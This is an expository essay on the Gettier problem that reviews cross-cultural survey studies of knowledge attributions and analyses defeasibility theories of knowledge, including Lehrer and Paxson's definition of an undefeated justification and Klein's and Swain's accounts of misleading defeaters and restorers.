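Another of the 2015 experiments tested whether people still attribute knowledge when something threatens to make a judgment false but fails. Darrel, an ecologist, sees a red speckled ground squirrel through his binoculars and records that there is at least one in the area. In one version, lookalike prairie dogs have invaded the park, but the animal he sees is a squirrel. Among 135 participants, who chose between "knows" and "only believes", 67% said that he knows, compared with 81% when the story had no prairie dogs and 16% when the animal was a prairie dog. The difference between 81% and 67% was not statistically significant, and Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw concluded that a failed threat does not significantly affect whether people see a judgment as knowledge.

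Hall and colleagues repeated the experiment in 19 countries and regions. They added a story about Gerald, who sees a real house among fakes, and one about Emma, who chooses a real diamond among fakes. Each participant read all three stories, each in a different version, and answered on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers later converted these answers to "knows" or "believes". They excluded nearly half of the 9,440 people who finished, mostly for failing comprehension questions, which left 4,826.

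| Story | No lookalikes mentioned | Real object among lookalikes | The object is a lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel's squirrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald's house | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma's diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |

In all three stories, people were less willing to say that the person knew when there were lookalikes. Overall, the odds of saying so were 1.86 times as high without them. The 2015 result gives an odds ratio of 2.00, but that study had so few participants that the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.77 to 5.21. Wesley Buckwalter and Ori Friedman therefore argued that the two studies had found much the same thing. They are right about the size of the effect, but the 2015 study was too small to support the conclusion that there was no effect.

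The replication is weaker evidence about Smith's case than its size might suggest. Darrel is looking at a squirrel and has no false belief about it, so his case resembles Goldman's barn, which some epistemologists do not count as a Gettier case. The percentages also vary widely between stories. Even when there were no fakes, only 35% said that Emma knows, whereas 90% had said so in the ordinary version of her story in the 2015 experiment. A single percentage without a control is therefore very little evidence.

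### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in the question can matter as much as changes in the story. When Simon Cullen repeated the survey about Jill's car in 2010, he left out the word "really" and asked whether Bob "knows" or "does not know". Of the North Americans he surveyed, 42% said that Bob knows, compared with 26% of Westerners in the original survey.

*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest evidence. It reports a survey of 2,838 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages. In the survey's story, Paul is worried about his wife, Mary Jones, who is late home from work. He phones a hospital and hears that a Mary Jones is there after a car crash. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack. The researchers analysed the answers of 2,230 people,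 leaving out anyone who misunderstood the story or thought Paul was unjustified in believing that his wife was in hospital.

They first asked whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital. Answers differed significantly from an even split at only 11 of the 24 sites, and at five of those, including the French and Italian ones, most people said that he knew. They later asked the same people to choose whether "he knew" or "he thought he knew" but "did not actually know". This time a clear majority, usually between 70% and 90%, said at 23 sites that he did not know. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to show much.

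One explanation is that people sometimes use "know" to mean "feel certain", as when a disappointed fan says, "I knew we were going to win." The longer question lets participants acknowledge Paul's certainty without granting him knowledge. But the phrase "did not actually know" could also make people doubt that someone knows something when he does. Asking the same question about an ordinary case of knowledge would test this, but the 24-site survey did not include such a case.

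Hall and colleagues made this comparison. After their main question, they asked whether Darrel knows or only feels like he knows, and the lookalikes again reduced the number of people who said he knows. So the wording can change how many people say that the person in a story knows, without removing the difference between that story and its control.

Researchers can also bias the results by asking only some participants a second question. Nagel and colleagues asked only those who had answered "knows" whether they meant it literally. Starmans and Friedman objected that this favoured denials of knowledge, since only these participants had a chance to change their answer.

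### Do the surveys bear on the definition?

Those who think they do can point out that Gettier was defining an ordinary word and appealed to a verdict he expected his readers to share. If competent speakers reject that verdict, "clearly" may describe only how philosophers talk. Machery and colleagues also found that people who scored high on conscientiousness were less likely to deny that Paul knows. They estimate that if 80% of the least conscientious people deny it, only about 60% of the most conscientious do. They see no reason to prefer either group's judgment, and conclude that we should suspend judgment in such cases. This seems too strong, since in their example most people in both groups deny that Paul knows.

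A common reply is that philosophers care about careful judgments, not quick survey answers. Machery and colleagues tested this with three puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Compared with people who got none right, those who got all three right had about twice the odds of denying knowledge on the simple question and nearly three times the odds on the longer one. This supports the reply, but earlier studies had found no such effect, and the puzzles measure how reflective people are in general, not how carefully they thought about Paul.

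Philosophers can also say that they are interested in a stricter state than the one people usually mean by "know". The surveys would then be irrelevant, but Gettier's cases would count against the JTB definition only as an account of that stricter state, and the definition might still be roughly right about everyday knowledge.

A unanimous survey would not settle the matter either. A defender of the definition could accept that everyone denies knowledge to Smith and still argue that we should overrule them to keep a simple account that works almost everywhere else. But she would have to say the same about every case that Zagzebski's recipe can produce, and explain why so many people make the same mistake. Overruling people's judgment is hard to justify when the person is right only because of something unrelated to her reasons, as Smith is about Barcelona. It is much easier to justify for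 Darrel and his squirrel, where most people in the replication granted knowledge and philosophers disagree, so we should not accept or reject a definition because of what it implies about him.

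## How Lehrer and Paxson define an undefeated justification

In Gettier's stories, Smith's evidence would stop supporting his beliefs if he learned that Jones will not get the job, or that Jones is driving a rented car. In their 1969 paper *Knowledge: Undefeated Justified True Belief*, Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson based a definition of knowledge on this weakness. They kept the requirements of truth, belief and justification, and added that no true statement may defeat the justification. "Defeat" was hard to define, and they revised their simple first definition twice, each time because of a counterexample.

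H. L. A. Hart took the word "defeasible" from property law and applied it to contracts, which can meet all the usual requirements and still be void because of fraud, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*. Roderick Chisholm wrote about evidence in a similar way in 1966. A piece of evidence may make a conclusion evident even though the same evidence, combined with a second evident proposition, does not.

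In Chisholm's account, the second proposition is itself evident to the person, so she is no longer justified in her conclusion. Lehrer and Paxson changed this by requiring only that the proposition be true. If she has never heard of it, she is still justified in her conclusion, but her conclusion is not knowledge.

### Basic and nonbasic knowledge

Lehrer and Paxson first distinguish nonbasic knowledge, which rests on evidence, from basic knowledge, which does not. If a woman knows from the wet streets that it rained overnight, her knowledge is nonbasic, since the statement that the streets are wet justifies her belief. A person S has basic knowledge that h exactly when h is true, S believes h, S is completely justified in believing h, and this justification does not depend on any evidence for h.

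Lehrer and Paxson do not commit themselves to any examples of basic knowledge. They mention a fortune-teller, invented by Peter Unger, whose predictions always come true although he has no evidence of his success and thinks he is usually wrong. If he knows what will happen, his knowledge is basic, but they do not say whether he knows. They also take no position on whether some memories and perceptions are basic knowledge. Hauptli (2013), in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's “Knowledge”*, points out that if there is basic knowledge, being completely justified cannot always consist in having reasons.

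Only nonbasic knowledge has to meet the new condition. S has nonbasic knowledge that h exactly when h is true, S believes h, and some statement p completely justifies S in believing h, with no other statement defeating this justification. Lehrer and Paxson define defeat only for the support that p gives to h, so the definition doesn't apply to basic knowledge, where there is no such p.

That explains why they could not apply the condition to basic knowledge, but it does not show that basic beliefs cannot be true by luck. *Theory of Knowledge* (Lehrer 1990) repeats Chisholm's example of a man who looks into a field and takes a dog for a sheep. Farther off he sees a real sheep but does not recognise it. His belief that he sees a sheep is therefore true, and Lehrer thinks it natural to call him completely justified without any reasoning. If so, the man meets every condition for basic knowledge,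 yet he does not know that he sees a sheep.

Lehrer and Paxson could reply that the man's belief is nonbasic because he has evidence for it, namely that the animal looks like a sheep. But the same reply would apply to nearly everything we see, leaving little basic knowledge. By 1990 Lehrer had dropped the exemption and required, for all knowledge, that the person be completely justified in some way that does not depend on any false statement, even one she does not use as a premise.

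### The first definition

Suppose that p completely justifies S in believing h. On the first definition, a statement q defeats this justification exactly when:

1. q is true, and
2. p and q together do not completely justify S in believing h.

Brian Skyrms's pyromaniac case shows how this works. A pyromaniac has struck many Sure-Fire matches, and every one has lit. He is about to strike another and believes that it will light when he does. Striking cannot light this match, but a burst of "Q-radiation" (which Skyrms made up) ignites it just as he strikes it. His belief is true and his evidence is excellent, but he does not know that the match will light.

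His evidence about the earlier matches is also true, so a false premise does not explain why he lacks knowledge. The first definition still gives the right result. Let q be the statement that striking this match will not cause it to light. Since q is true, we can add it to the record of earlier matches, and the record then no longer supports the belief that this one will light.

To apply the definition, we add q to S's existing evidence and ask how good the combined evidence is, not what S's situation would be if he had discovered q. The difference matters in an example of Richard Feldman's, which de Almeida and Fett discuss. Smith knows that his radio is off. At that moment a station is playing a Neil Diamond song, and Smith could have learned this only by having the radio on. Feldman considers a version of the condition on which a truth defeats S's justification if S would lose that justification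 were he justified in believing the truth. On this version Smith doesn't know that his radio is off, since if he had learned about the song, the radio would have been on. Lehrer and Paxson's definition avoids this result, because adding the fact about the song to Smith's actual evidence leaves him with as much reason as before to think that his radio is off.

The condition requires only that at least one p be undefeated, so Lehrer's Smith knows that someone in his office owns a Ford even though he is wrong about Brown's car. The truth about Brown defeats one of his justifications but not the one based on Jones.

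### Tom Grabit and Mr. Nogot

Lehrer and Paxson showed that the first definition is too strict with a story about a library theft. A professor sees a man hide a library book under his coat and leave, and correctly identifies him as his student Tom Grabit. The professor does not know that Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away that day and that his identical twin, John, was in the library.

It is true that Mrs. Grabit said this. If we add that fact to what the professor saw, he is no longer completely justified in believing that Tom took the book, because it might have been John. So under the first definition, the fact that she said it defeats his justification, and he does not know that Tom took the book. But Mrs. Grabit is a compulsive liar, and John does not exist. Lehrer and Paxson think the professor obviously knew all along that Tom took the book.

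They compare this with a case in which a truth ought to defeat a justification. A teacher has excellent evidence that Mr. Nogot, a student in his class, owns a Ford, and concludes that someone in the class owns one. Nogot doesn't own a Ford, but another student, Mr. Havit, does, though the teacher has no evidence of it. This is a variation on Gettier's second case, with Havit's car in place of Brown's trip to Barcelona. The teacher doesn't know that someone in his class owns a Ford, because the fact that Nogot doesn't own one defeats his only justification.

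Both truths would damage the person's evidence if we added them to it. Lehrer and Paxson locate the difference in what each justification depends on. The teacher's depends on his being completely justified in rejecting the statement that Nogot owns no Ford. The professor's does not depend on his being completely justified in believing that Mrs. Grabit kept quiet, since he had no beliefs about her and no grounds for any. They therefore added a third clause:

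3. S is completely justified in believing that q is false.

It is true that Nogot owns no Ford, but the teacher is completely justified in believing this false, so it still defeats his justification. Mrs. Grabit's statement no longer defeats the professor's justification, because he is not completely justified in believing that she didn't make it.

The new clause concerns what S is justified in believing, not what he actually believes. This helps with a case from one of Lehrer's earlier books, which Mattey (2002) describes in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*. In this version the car is a Ferrari, and a cleverer teacher only wants to know whether anyone in her class owns one, so she never concludes that Nogot does. She goes directly from the evidence about Nogot to the general claim, which is safer because another student might own one. She has no false belief to which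 a rule like Michael Clark's could apply. But she would be completely justified in believing that Nogot owns a Ferrari, so the fact that he does not own one still defeats her justification.

However, the third clause requires less than the explanation that led to it. Lehrer and Paxson explain that the justification *depends on* S's being completely justified in believing q false, but the clause requires only that S be completely justified in believing this, whether or not anything depends on it. Suppose a colleague whom the professor trusts has told him that Mrs. Grabit was under anaesthetic all day. The colleague had the wrong day, and she did tell her story about John. The professor is now completely justified in believing that she said nothing, so the statement that she told the story satisfies the third clause as well as the first two. The professor would lose his knowledge of the theft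 because of his colleague's mistake, even though he still relies only on what he saw in the library.

The third clause also makes Mrs. Grabit's dishonesty irrelevant, because her statement fails to meet it whether or not she is a liar. Yet we become confident that the professor knows only when we hear that she is a liar and that John is imaginary. Later accounts give her dishonesty a larger role. They treat her statement as a misleading defeater, either because it undermines the justification by supporting a falsehood or because a further truth, called a restorer, cancels its effect.

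### Why the second definition needs another clause

Lehrer and Paxson considered their second definition basically right but found a technical problem in it. Suppose the professor was born in St. Paul but has excellent evidence that he was born somewhere else. This has nothing to do with library books. Now consider one long statement:

> I was born in St. Paul, and Mrs. Grabit said that Tom was away and his twin was in the library.

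Both halves are true, so the statement is true. The professor is completely justified in believing it false, because an "and" statement is false if either half is, and he is completely justified in believing that he was not born in St. Paul. If we add the statement to his evidence about the theft, its second half undermines that evidence as it did before. The statement therefore meets all three clauses, and the professor once again does not know who took the book.

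The problem extends beyond people who are wrong about their birthplace to anyone with a well-supported false belief, and almost everyone has at least one. We can join the truth that contradicts that belief to whatever misleading testimony exists, so the second definition would deny nearly everyone as much knowledge as the first does.

Lehrer and Paxson's final definition adds a clause about what follows logically from q:

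4. If a consequence of q, added to p, would leave S without complete justification for h, then S is completely justified in believing that this consequence is false.

The long statement entails that Mrs. Grabit said what she did. If this fact alone is added to the professor's evidence, the evidence no longer completely justifies his belief, and he is not completely justified in believing that she didn't say it. The long statement therefore fails the fourth clause and does not defeat his justification.

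The table gives the results of the three definitions as Lehrer and Paxson apply them. The truth should defeat the justification in the first two cases, where the person does not know, but not in the last two, where the professor knows.

| Truth added to the evidence | First definition | Second definition | Final definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking the match will not cause it to light | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats |
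| Nogot does not own a Ford | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats |
| Mrs. Grabit said that Tom's twin was in the library | Defeats (wrong) | Does not defeat | Does not defeat |
| The professor was born in St. Paul, and Mrs. Grabit said so | Defeats (wrong) | Defeats (wrong) | Does not defeat |

### Applying the final definition to Gettier's first case

Smith believes h, that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. His evidence, p, is that he counted ten coins in Jones's pocket and that the president assured him Jones would be selected. The obvious candidate for q is that Jones will not get the job.

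It is best to let p be Smith's evidence, which is the president's assurance and the coin count, and not the false proposition he inferred from it, that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. That proposition contradicts q. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, including h, so using the proposition as p would require a special rule that contradictions justify nothing. De Almeida and Fett do treat a contradictory pair as failing to justify. Smith's evidence is consistent with q, so no such rule is needed.

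The first clause requires q to be true, and it is, since Smith will get the job himself.

The second clause requires that p and q together not completely justify h. With q added, Smith's evidence is that the president told him Jones would be selected, that Jones has ten coins, and that Jones will not be selected. Smith cannot tell from this how many coins the successful man has.

Smith would be justified in believing h again if he also learned that he himself will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. But the definition requires that no statement defeat the justification, and q is still a defeater even though a longer statement would give Smith a new reason to believe h. For Lehrer and Paxson, then, we need to imagine Smith learning only one damaging truth, provided that it meets the other clauses.

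The third clause requires Smith to be completely justified in believing q false. He is, because the president assured him that Jones would be selected, and Gettier stipulated that this was strong evidence.

The fourth clause is harder to check, because infinitely many statements follow from q. Many of them do not undermine Smith's evidence. For example, "Jones will not get the job, or Vienna is in Austria" follows from q, but adding it to his evidence changes nothing, because he already knows that Vienna is in Austria. Other consequences of q would undermine his evidence, but the clause allows this if he is completely justified in believing them false. One is that Jones will not both get the job and have ten coins in his pocket. Smith is completely justified in believing this false, since he is completely justified in believing Gettier's two-part proposition.

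Now take a consequence of a less convenient kind:

> Jones will not get the job, or the president's secretary says that Smith has been chosen.

This follows from q, whether or not the secretary has said anything. If we add only this statement to Smith's evidence, he learns that either Jones will not be hired or someone close to the president contradicts what the president told him. He is not completely justified in either case in thinking that Jones will be hired, so he loses his justification for h. The fourth clause therefore requires him to be completely justified in believing that the "or" statement is false, and so in believing that the secretary has said no such thing. But Smith has no more evidence about what the secretary has said than the professor has about Mrs. Grabit.

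So q seems to fail the fourth clause, and the final definition, read literally, does not count it as a defeater. Adding "or Nogot's mother says that he borrowed the car" to the fact that Nogot owns no Ford has the same effect. This should work on almost any defeater, since there is nearly always something damaging that someone might have said and that the believer cannot rule out. The clause meant to let the professor count as knowing would then let Smith count as knowing too, and the definition would reduce to JTB.

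Lehrer and Paxson clearly did not intend this. They wanted to stop people from attaching an irrelevant truth to a misleading one with "and", but did not guard against weakening a good defeater with "or". A natural repair is to apply the fourth clause only to the parts of q joined by "and", rather than to everything that follows from q. The long statement about St. Paul has two such parts, while "Jones will not get the job" has only one.

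But this makes the result depend on how we word q. "Jones will not get the job" is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "Jones will not get the job or the secretary says that Smith has been chosen" and "Jones will not get the job or the secretary does not say that Smith has been chosen." The first conjunct is the troublesome consequence again. A full repair would need an account of which consequences are relevant, and the paper does not give one. The idea behind the clause still seems sound, and in practice we can apply it by asking whether S can reject q only because of an unrelated falsehood.

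### The case against Skyrms and Chisholm

Skyrms and Chisholm had already proposed definitions that exclude Gettier's cases. Lehrer and Paxson objected that both definitions also exclude much ordinary knowledge.

Skyrms recognised two ways of knowing something on the basis of evidence. A person may deduce it from something else she knows, or she may believe it directly on good evidence, without going through an intermediate statement that her evidence supports and that entails it. On this account, the teacher who infers his conclusion from "Nogot owns a Ford" lacks knowledge. He does not know the intermediate statement, since it is false, and he did not reach his conclusion directly.

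This rule can exclude ordinary knowledge. Suppose we know that a traveller arrived from a certain city today, and we know from the timetable that only two flights came from there, so we know he took one of them. We also have good but misleading evidence that he took the morning flight, when he took the evening one. We may now believe that he took one of the two flights partly because we believe he took the morning one. Our reasoning then includes a false intermediate statement of the kind that Skyrms prohibits. Yet our mistake about the morning flight should not take away our knowledge that he took one of the two, because the timetable still supports it.

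On Lehrer and Paxson's account, p can be the information about the timetable and the traveller's arrival. The truth that he did not take the morning flight does not defeat this justification, since p and this truth together still imply that he came on one of the two flights. Skyrms could reply that we believe the conclusion directly as well as through the false statement, and that the direct inference is enough. He would then have to allow an inference through a false statement alongside a good one, which Lehrer and Paxson already allow by requiring that some p be undefeated.

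Chisholm proposed a broader restriction, which required, roughly, that the evidence for a known proposition not justify any false proposition. Under it, the teacher does not know that anyone in the class owns a Ford, because the teacher's evidence justifies the false proposition that Nogot owns one.

The difficulty is that good evidence nearly always supports some falsehood. When the professor watches Tom leave with the book, he may be completely justified in believing that Tom is wearing his own coat. If Tom borrowed the coat, the professor's evidence justifies something false, and on Chisholm's requirement he does not know that Tom took the book. Decades later, in a passage that Mattey quotes, Lehrer still suggested that whatever justifies us in accepting anything may also justify us in accepting some false statements.

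Under Lehrer and Paxson's definition, the fact that the coat is not Tom's does not defeat the professor's justification. He is completely justified in believing that the coat is Tom's, but adding the truth to his evidence would leave him as sure as before about who took the book. A falsehood that the evidence supports matters only if correcting it would damage the justification for h. This is the main advantage of their approach over Skyrms's and Chisholm's, and it does not depend on the details of the fourth clause.

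### What "completely justifies" leaves undefined

The words "completely justified" or "completely justifies" appear in the definitions of basic and nonbasic knowledge and in three of the four clauses on defeat. Hauptli sees a tension in saying that p *completely* justifies a belief when a further truth q could defeat that justification. There is no contradiction if "completely" describes what p does without q. But the word suggests a justification to which nothing could be added, and Lehrer and Paxson cannot mean that. Their third clause applies only if S is completely justified in believing that q is false when q is true. If complete justification guaranteed truth, nobody could be in that position, and no statement would defeat a justification.

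Lehrer's later book gives some idea of how much justification a belief needs to be completely justified. He is justified in believing that his secretary is in her office, because she usually is at that hour, but he is not completely justified, because he cannot exclude the possibility that she is out on an errand. He calls his use of the phrase "somewhat technical" and leaves its analysis to later chapters, where he argues that complete justification depends on how well a belief fits with the other things the person accepts.

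The errand does not settle where the limit lies, since the professor cannot rule out an identical twin just by looking at Tom. Hauptli quotes Ralph Baergen's objection that if complete justification is the highest possible degree of justification, we rarely or never have it. If a lower degree is enough, we need a way to determine it.

A stricter standard of complete justification has two opposite effects on how much people know, so choosing a strict standard is not a safe default. It reduces what people know by making it harder for p to justify h completely and easier for an added truth to bring the support below the standard. But it also makes it harder for S to be completely justified in believing q false, so fewer truths meet the third clause, fewer justifications are defeated, and people know more.

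A fixed standard also lets minor truths defeat a justification too easily. Suppose that complete justification requires a probability of 95%, and that what the professor saw makes it 96% likely that Tom took the book. The professor also had every reason to think that a lamp near the shelves was brighter than it was. If adding the truth about the lamp to his evidence lowers the probability to 94%, it defeats his justification, even though he saw Tom well enough to recognise him and was right that Tom took the book.

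Probability causes a worse problem in the Grabit case itself. Before we hear the story, it is extremely unlikely that a student's mother has just announced that his identical twin was in the library. If high probability were enough for complete justification, the professor would be completely justified in believing that Mrs. Grabit had not said this. Her statement would then meet the third clause, and he would not know who took the book. To conclude that he does know, Lehrer and Paxson need complete justification to require more than high probability, such as some evidence about Mrs. Grabit in particular.

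But suppose John is real and was standing in the next aisle, though Tom still took the book. Many people would doubt that the professor knows, since he would have said "Tom" just as confidently if he had seen John. For John's presence to defeat his justification, the professor must be completely justified in believing that Tom has no twin in the library. He has never heard of a twin, but he has never checked either. If complete justification requires specific evidence, he lacks it, and the definition implies that he knows. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why he is not also completely justified in believing that Mrs. Grabit said nothing.

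Goldman's driver among the fake barns raises the same question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the fact that most of the local "barns" are fakes as a defeater, because adding it to the driver's evidence would leave him unjustified. On Lehrer and Paxson's final definition, this fact is a defeater only if he was also completely justified in believing that most of them were real. In the encyclopedia's version, he knows that barns are common in that part of the state and has no reason to suspect anything. Whether this completely justifies his belief depends on the standard for complete justification, which the 1969 paper does not give.

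## How to tell a genuine defeater from a misleading one

Lehrer and Paxson's definition implies that the professor knows Tom Grabit stole the library book, regardless of what Tom's mother, Mrs. Grabit, has said about a twin. Peter Klein reached the same verdict from two facts that their definition ignores, that Mrs. Grabit is a liar and that Tom has no twin. In his view, a truth takes away someone's knowledge only if it can damage her justification without depending on a falsehood.

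### Klein's defeating chains

Klein's first definition, from 1971, made no such exception. Williams (2016), in *Still a New Problem for Defeasibility*, quotes its last condition: there is no truth such that, if it became evident to S, p would no longer be evident to S. That Mrs. Grabit made her statement is such a truth, so the 1971 definition wrongly implies that the professor does not know. In his 1981 book *Certainty*, Klein therefore examined how a truth defeats a justification.

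A justification can be a chain in which evidence e supports e1, e1 supports e2, and so on up to the belief h. Fett (2019), in *Anulabilidade epistêmica e o problema de Gettier*, quotes Klein's later account of how a true proposition d can break such a chain. It can do so directly, if adding d to one of the links means that link no longer supports the next. It can also do so indirectly, if d makes another proposition d1 plausible, d1 makes d2 plausible, and so on until some dn breaks the chain. The initiating defeater is d, and the effective defeater is the proposition that breaks the chain. In the direct case, d is both.

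Suppose a rental company's records list the Ford that Mr. Nogot drives. This makes it plausible that he has rented the car and so does not own it. If he does not own it, his teacher's evidence no longer supports the belief that someone in the class owns a Ford. The defeat is genuine because every proposition in this chain is true.

In the Grabit case, the initiating defeater is the truth that Mrs. Grabit told her story. Her telling it makes the effective defeater plausible, which is the claim that Tom's twin took the book. That claim would destroy the professor's justification, but it is false, so the initiating defeater is misleading. On Klein's 1981 definition, someone with a justified true belief has knowledge if every initiating defeater is misleading.

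De Almeida and Fett argue that the falsehood in a misleading chain is always the effective defeater. A false link cannot give the next one the kind of support that knowledge needs, so the chain stops at the first falsehood. They add that the step to this falsehood is never a strict deduction, because a truth cannot entail a falsehood. Mrs. Grabit's words, for example, are evidence of a twin but do not entail that there is one.

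Fett reports a doubt from Rogel de Oliveira, who suggested that the professor would lose his justification just by learning what Mrs. Grabit had said, without relying on any falsehood. Fett replies that her statement would not undermine the professor's belief unless he also accepted that the twin took the book or that she was reliable, and both are false. But the professor could simply be unsure whether to trust her, which would be reasonable if he knew nothing else about her. Fett's better answer is that even if her statement defeats his justification directly, a further truth restores it, and nothing cancels that truth's effect in turn.

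### Restorers and Swain's condition

Such a further truth is a restorer, or in Klein's phrase a "defeater-eater". In the Grabit case, the restorer is that Mrs. Grabit is a compulsive liar and Tom has no twin. If we add both her statement and this truth to what the professor saw, he is as justified as he was before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this way of handling misleading defeaters from Klein's, and associates it with John Barker, John Pollock and Marshall Swain.

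Swain had noticed in 1974 that new information can leave someone worse off even though it brings him closer to having all of it. His 1981 definition therefore asks what would happen if we corrected all of a person's potential mistakes together. Valcarenghi (2010), in *Os anulabilismos de Klein e de Swain e o problema de Gettier*, gives the definition in full. Slightly simplified, S's belief that h, based on reasons R, is indefeasibly justified exactly when:

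1. S is justified in believing h on the basis of R, and
2. S could still have been justified in believing h, on essentially the same reasons, if she had justifiably rejected every falsehood that she would be justified in believing, and her situation had otherwise changed as little as possible.

Suppose the professor's evidence supports two falsehoods: that nobody in Tom's family has mentioned a twin, and that Tom's mother would tell the truth about her son. If we corrected only the first, the professor would no longer be justified in believing that Tom took the book. If we also corrected the second, he would be justified again. The mother's statement about a twin is a defeater, but it is ultimately defeated, so the professor knows that Tom took the book.

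The words "essentially the same reasons" rule out knowledge in the Nogot case. If we corrected all the teacher's mistakes, he might find out that Havit owns a Ford and again be justified in believing that someone in the class owns one, but his original reasons were all about Nogot.

### What to keep fixed when adding a truth

Both accounts involve adding truths to what a person believes, and it is easy to change other things by accident. This happens in the radio case with Feldman's version of the condition, which imagines the person justified in believing the added truth. Smith could have learned about the song only by switching his radio on. De Almeida and Fett agree that the case refutes this version. They trace the mistake to an unstated principle that a justification must survive in the nearest possible situation where the person believes the added truth. In that situation Smith can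 hear the radio, which gives him evidence he does not have in the actual case.

They also object to the word "justified" in Feldman's condition. The teacher is justified in believing that Nogot owns a Ford, and the obvious defeater is that Nogot does not own one. If we had to suppose that the teacher was also justified in believing the defeater, he would be justified in believing two contradictory statements. Most philosophers think this is impossible, so the condition would rule out the most obvious defeaters. One could reply that good grounds for believing the defeater would cancel his grounds for the original belief, but this again gives him evidence he does not have. It is better to add the defeater without supposing that he has any grounds for it.

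Fett finds the same mistake in Klein's 1971 definition, which asks what would happen if the truth "became evident" to S.

### Misleading evidence that other people have

In one of Gilbert Harman's cases, Jill reads in a newspaper that a political leader has been assassinated. The story is true, and its author witnessed the killing. Loyalists have falsely said on national television that the bullet killed a member of the leader's entourage instead, but Jill missed the broadcast and still believes the newspaper. Harman thinks she does not know that the leader was assassinated.

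The broadcast seems to threaten her justification only by suggesting a falsehood, that the leader is alive. In 1976 Klein said that a similar case of Harman's looked very much like the Grabit case. Would the professor stop knowing who took the book if newspapers repeated Mrs. Grabit's story, and if so, how many would it take? But Klein also allowed for Harman's verdict. Those who agree with Harman can say that when enough usually reliable sources deny something, their denial alone defeats the justification for believing it. The defeat is then genuine, because it is true that the sources denied it.

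De Almeida and Fett count this flexibility as a strength, because people disagree about such cases and each side can use the theory to explain its verdict. Levy (1977), in *Defeasibility Theories of Knowledge*, also thought that theories of this kind handled Harman's cases well. But Rodrigo Borges objects that the theory gives no principled way to tell when contrary evidence defeats knowledge. We seem to have to decide first whether Jill knows and then pick the chain that fits. Fett, who reports the objection, answers that the theory gives definite results in clear cases and shows what the dispute is about in the others. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether Jill knows. The flexibility also makes the theory's explanation of the Grabit case less secure, since someone could equally say that Mrs. Grabit's statement defeats knowledge directly.

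De Almeida and Fett describe an effective defeater as something that either contradicts one of the person's beliefs or gives a reason to think that her belief is not justified. If the broadcast is supposed to count against Jill's justification by implying that her newspaper is a poor guide to what happened, that implication is false, since the reporter saw the killing. On this reading, Jill knows. Anyone who still agrees with Harman must hold that a denial can defeat her justification simply because many people have heard it, even if her own source is excellent.

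According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pollock and Richard Swinburne hold something like this view. They think a truth that suggests a defect in someone's justification can defeat her knowledge if most people in her society believe it. The encyclopedia notes that they would apparently have to say that Mrs. Grabit could take away the professor's knowledge by telling her lie in public.

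Another suggestion is that only evidence within easy reach counts as a genuine defeater. In a second example of Harman's, your friend Donald has gone to Italy, but as a trick he arranges for you to get letters from him postmarked San Francisco. They are lying unopened in your pile of mail. One could say that they defeat your knowledge that he is in Italy because you could easily read them, but then we need to specify how easy is easy enough. Harman once required that there be no "special" evidence against a belief and, as Levy notes, admitted that the word "is and is meant to be a fudge". Unseen facts raise a similar question about justification, since beliefs are often said to lose their justification through external facts as well as through evidence the believer has, as Graf (2025) notes in *The No Defeater Clause*.

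Richard Foley's 2012 objection also concerns an unopened letter. In Klein's original case, Loretta works out that she owes $500 in tax and asks her accountant to check her return. He finds no errors but mistakenly writes back, "Your return contains errors." Klein thinks Loretta knows what she owes before she opens the letter, since the letter can damage her justification only by making a falsehood plausible.

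Foley adds that if Loretta had opened the letter, she would have phoned the accountant's office and found that he was on vacation. His supervisor and two colleagues would have assured her that he was extremely careful. Foley expects some readers to become less sure that Loretta knows, and he asks which truth is now a genuine defeater.

De Almeida and Fett reply that this is Harman's case again, so some people will count the letter as a genuine defeater and others will not. But Klein's account supports a firmer answer. What the colleagues would say about the accountant may all be true, but it counts against Loretta's figure only if he meant what he wrote, and he did not. Their testimony would make the false claim that he meant it more convincing. So Foley's additions do not make the letter a genuine defeater, and a reader who thinks they take away Loretta's knowledge disagrees with Klein's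 test.

### Does every Gettier case have a restorer?

Turri argues that restorers, which were meant to save the indefeasibility theory, make it count some Gettier cases as knowledge. In his formulation, evidence E is ultimately undefeated if, for every fact F that stops E from justifying the belief, there is a further fact F* such that E, F and F* together justify it. Suppose Dr. Lamb has excellent evidence that her student Linus owns a Lamborghini, and she concludes that at least one of her students owns one. Linus has only borrowed the car, but another student does own one. Let F be that Linus does not own the car, and F* that the other student owns one. F* entails Dr. Lamb's conclusion, so adding it makes her justified again, and the formula wrongly implies that she knows.

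The problem would extend to every Gettier case. The belief in such a case is true, so we can always choose F* to be the fact that makes it true.

De Almeida and Fett reply with a distinction from Klein's 1981 book between restoring a justification and creating a new one. The young woman's car would give Dr. Lamb a new reason for her belief, but Dr. Lamb does not have this reason, and her evidence about Linus is still misleading. They define a restorer as a truth that implies the negation of the would-be effective defeater. The young woman's owning a Lamborghini does not imply that Linus owns one, so it isn't a restorer. The fact that Tom Grabit has no twin is a restorer, because it implies that no twin took the book.

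The distinction also explains why Gettier's Smith lacks knowledge. If he learned that he will get the job and that he has ten coins in his own pocket, he would be justified again, but these facts would give him a new reason rather than repair his old one. Fett says that Klein himself overlooked this distinction in 2017, when he allowed that restorers might turn every Gettier case into knowledge.

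Fett's thesis adds that a restorer must not be able to justify the belief on its own. This would not be enough without the other requirement. Suppose the young woman owns a car of the same make as the one Linus drives. This fact alone does not show that anyone owns a Lamborghini, but together with the evidence that Linus drives one, it shows that she does. It therefore passes Fett's extra test, but it does not restore Dr. Lamb's justification because it does not imply that Linus owns the car he drives.

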